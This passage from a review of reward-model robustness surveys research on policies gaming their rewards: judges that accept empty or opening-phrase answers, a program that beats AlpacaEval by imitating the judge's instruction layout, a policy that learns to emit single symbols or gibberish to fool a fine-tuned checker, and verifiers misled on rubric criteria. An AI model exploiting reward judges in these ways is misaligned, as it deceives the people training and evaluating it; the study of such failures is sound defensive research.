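| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

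A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5 72B accepts more than four times as many empty responses. It also accepts far more than Qwen2.5 7B. Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

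Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on maths than on general questions. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the larger model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the correct answer fitted the question, which it always does, and paying little attention to the response. On a set of more general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many responses to such questions are impossible to judge without seeing the question.

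With a judge like this, a policy can earn more reward by not attempting the problem. If it solves half of its problems, honest attempts earn an average of 0.5, while a response containing only the opening phrase earns about 0.88 on GSM8K. A KL penalty may not prevent the policy from switching, because the phrase is a normal way to begin an answer and the policy only has to stop there. Even if the reference model stops there only once in a million responses, the penalty at β = 0.01 is just 0.14 points.

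Master-RM-7B, in the last row, is the team's repaired judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 160,000 judged responses, plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong. Most of the improvement seems to come from the ordinary examples. Other researchers had already trained a judge from the same model on the 160,000 responses alone, and it accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test responses was gibberish, so it isn't clear how far the repair extends.

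Judges that compare two responses have a similar weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, the program won 86.5% of comparisons after the usual correction for length, while the best verified language model won 57.5%. It also beat the best verified results on two other benchmarks.

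Responses that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful response imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread which text it was supposed to compare. People designed this layout and an automated search improved it, whereas a policy would have to find something similar by itself. But the search used only ten public prompts and the result worked on hundreds of others, so one such discovery could raise the reward on nearly every prompt in a training run.

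### Checkers for verifiable answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for maths and found that more than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. Since these checkers compare only final answers, a policy could still get full marks for gibberish followed by the correct result, but it would have to find that result.

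The checkers' usual mistake is to reject correct answers. They rejected 14% of them on average, often because the answer was in an unexpected format, such as 0.5π instead of 90°. The problem was worse with stronger policies and harder questions, and on general science questions one checker recognised only 47% of correct answers. Under GRPO, a rejected correct answer acts like a low outlier if the checker accepts the rest of the group.

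A hybrid checker, in which a language model rechecks whatever the program rejects, can recover some of these answers. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, a policy trained with GRPO averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

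Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second checker to make it more accurate. Its recall on the difficult cases rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but the policy trained with it did worse. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the reward assigned by GPT-4o, an outside judge, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with either a single symbol or long, meaningless text.

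This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce gibberish. The policy produced it without the token substitution used in the experiment on scalar reward models, and with a reward that could never exceed 1.

The team also tested checkers directly, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows how often three of these kinds passed. A misleading prefix is an opening that asserts the answer is correct.

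| Checker | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checker before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Second checker after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify 3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The original checker accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses. That doesn't explain why a policy built on the same language model exploited the fine-tuned version. The difference may be partly luck, if only one of the two policies happened to find a way to fool its checker.

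Qwen2.5 72B did very well in this test, but in the study by Zhao and colleagues it accepted 70% to 87% of blank or punctuation-only answers on a maths benchmark. The two teams used different problems and gave the judge different instructions. A judge's robustness therefore depends heavily on its set-up.

xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes it safer, because a response has no chain of reasoning to lead astray. That can't be sufficient, since Qwen2.5 72B also gave direct verdicts when it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Their other explanation, that training on right-or-wrong labels teaches a model to ignore superficial features, fits both studies better. When they trained a policy with xVerify, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's and performance didn't collapse.

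### Rubrics

Each prompt has its own rubric, and a language model, the verifier, marks each criterion, such as "identifies the correct diagnosis", as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢVᵢ(x, y) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and Vᵢ is 1 or 0. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and nonsense has to fool the verifier on several criteria to get full marks.

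Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors in such a reward do the most harm. They assume that true quality and the score are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference model's responses. Write q(u) for the true quality of responses with score u. The best policy under a KL penalty then has an average quality of

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

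The factor e^(u/β) gives the highest scores nearly all the weight. The next table applies the formula with β = 0.01. The KL divergence is 3.6 nats in every row because it depends only on how the scores are spread.

| Error in the scores | Average quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Worst tenth of responses in reverse order | 0.99 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.91 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 0.36 |

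Errors among low-scoring responses do no harm. The paper concludes that a reward has to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, and failing to do so is the error in the third row. But by the same formula, a few terrible responses with top scores do far more damage than that error.

The researchers refined their rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and one trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4%. In longer runs, performance peaked early and fell rapidly with the original rubrics. The refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment couldn't detect a bias that affected both.

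Rubrics can fail because the verifier misjudges whether a response meets the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions and had three stronger language models check the verifier's marks. They counted how many of the criteria that a policy had only just learned to satisfy all three models rejected.

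With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and the benchmark results kept improving. The wrongly credited responses typically met half of a two-part criterion, left a required point unstated or covered only the general topic, and they were rarely absurd.

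Even accurate marking doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that when the same study used strong verification, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should mention, so the policy learned to mention more. Its answers became more complete but also more long-winded and less accurate. Scalar reward models also encourage this kind of padding, which a policy can produce without fooling the verifier.

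*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's discretion. Where a criterion has a definite answer, the language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Other criteria still go to a judge. A response gets zero if it fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the rest, or if it gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages. The rules on loops and mixed languages catch some nonsense before its content is scored.

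The test of the method used questions about images, with 250 faulty responses of each kind. The table shows how often the system wrongly gave credit for a criterion.

| Faulty response | With program checks | Judge only |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Written to fool the system | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Irrelevant responses rarely earn credit under this criterion-by-criterion reward, although scalar reward models have often overrated them. If errors on different criteria were independent, an irrelevant response would pass three criteria about three times in a million. The errors probably aren't independent, since a language model that misjudges a response on one criterion may misjudge it on all of them. The program checks help only modestly, and deliberately deceptive responses still get credit for nearly one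 criterion in five.

Other remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the criteria at every training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. Neither method can penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy and dropping the constant for each prompt gives the policy's implicit reward,

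r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

and DPO puts this into the Bradley–Terry loss. Raising a response's implicit reward means making it more likely.

The implicit reward has no fixed limits, but high values must be rare among the reference model's responses. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of e^(r/β) over those responses is also 1. The probability that the reference model writes a response with an implicit reward of s or more is therefore at most e^(−s/β). At β = 0.1, this limit is about two in a billion for a reward of 2 or more. This rules out the heavy tails that make a KL penalty ineffective.

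Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't keep the policy away from strange responses, because its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a comparison, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 10%. If training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49 at β = 0.1. The total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to about 99%, and the data don't show whether those responses are any good.

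*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily during training, so probability shifted to other responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23 in a toy example with eight possible responses.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes that the loss is to blame. It proves that DPO never produces an unseen response that has zero probability under the reference model, and suggests that PPO's advantage comes from its explicit KL penalty. The proof offers little protection in practice, because language models give every string a nonzero probability. A falling probability for the preferred response isn't always harmful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, win rates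 rose at first as this probability fell, and declined only later. With weak constraints on drift from the reference model, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data.

The implicit reward is also less reliable on unfamiliar responses than a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same comparisons. The two were equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the separate reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time, by three percentage points on average and seven at most. When they used each to choose further training examples, the policy that relied on the separate model won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 after two rounds, and the other won 11.1%.

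*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific words. The implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so making one answer more likely may not make a paraphrase more likely, and may even make it less so. A separate reward model scores the hidden state, which tends to be similar for an answer and its paraphrase. In the paper's tests, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

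They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward model is worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained such a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It was right 99.3% of the time but produced no valid routes.

Implicit rewards can also track length too closely on unfamiliar text. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little connection between length and implicit reward on the training comparisons, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained policies' own answers. None of these studies scored gibberish, so how implicit rewards score it remains unknown.

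### What do laboratories use?

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for maths and code when training R1 (2025), a model trained to reason step by step. It avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because the policy may exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. It still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training with them led the policy to exploit them.

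Other developers divide the work in a similar way. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) describes rules for tasks with precise requirements, a judge for questions with a reference answer, and a scalar reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also keeps a scalar reward model. According to its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek moved further away from scalar reward models and uses a language model to grade general tasks against a rubric for each prompt. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish few details about their rewards, so these reports don't show how common scalar reward models are overall.
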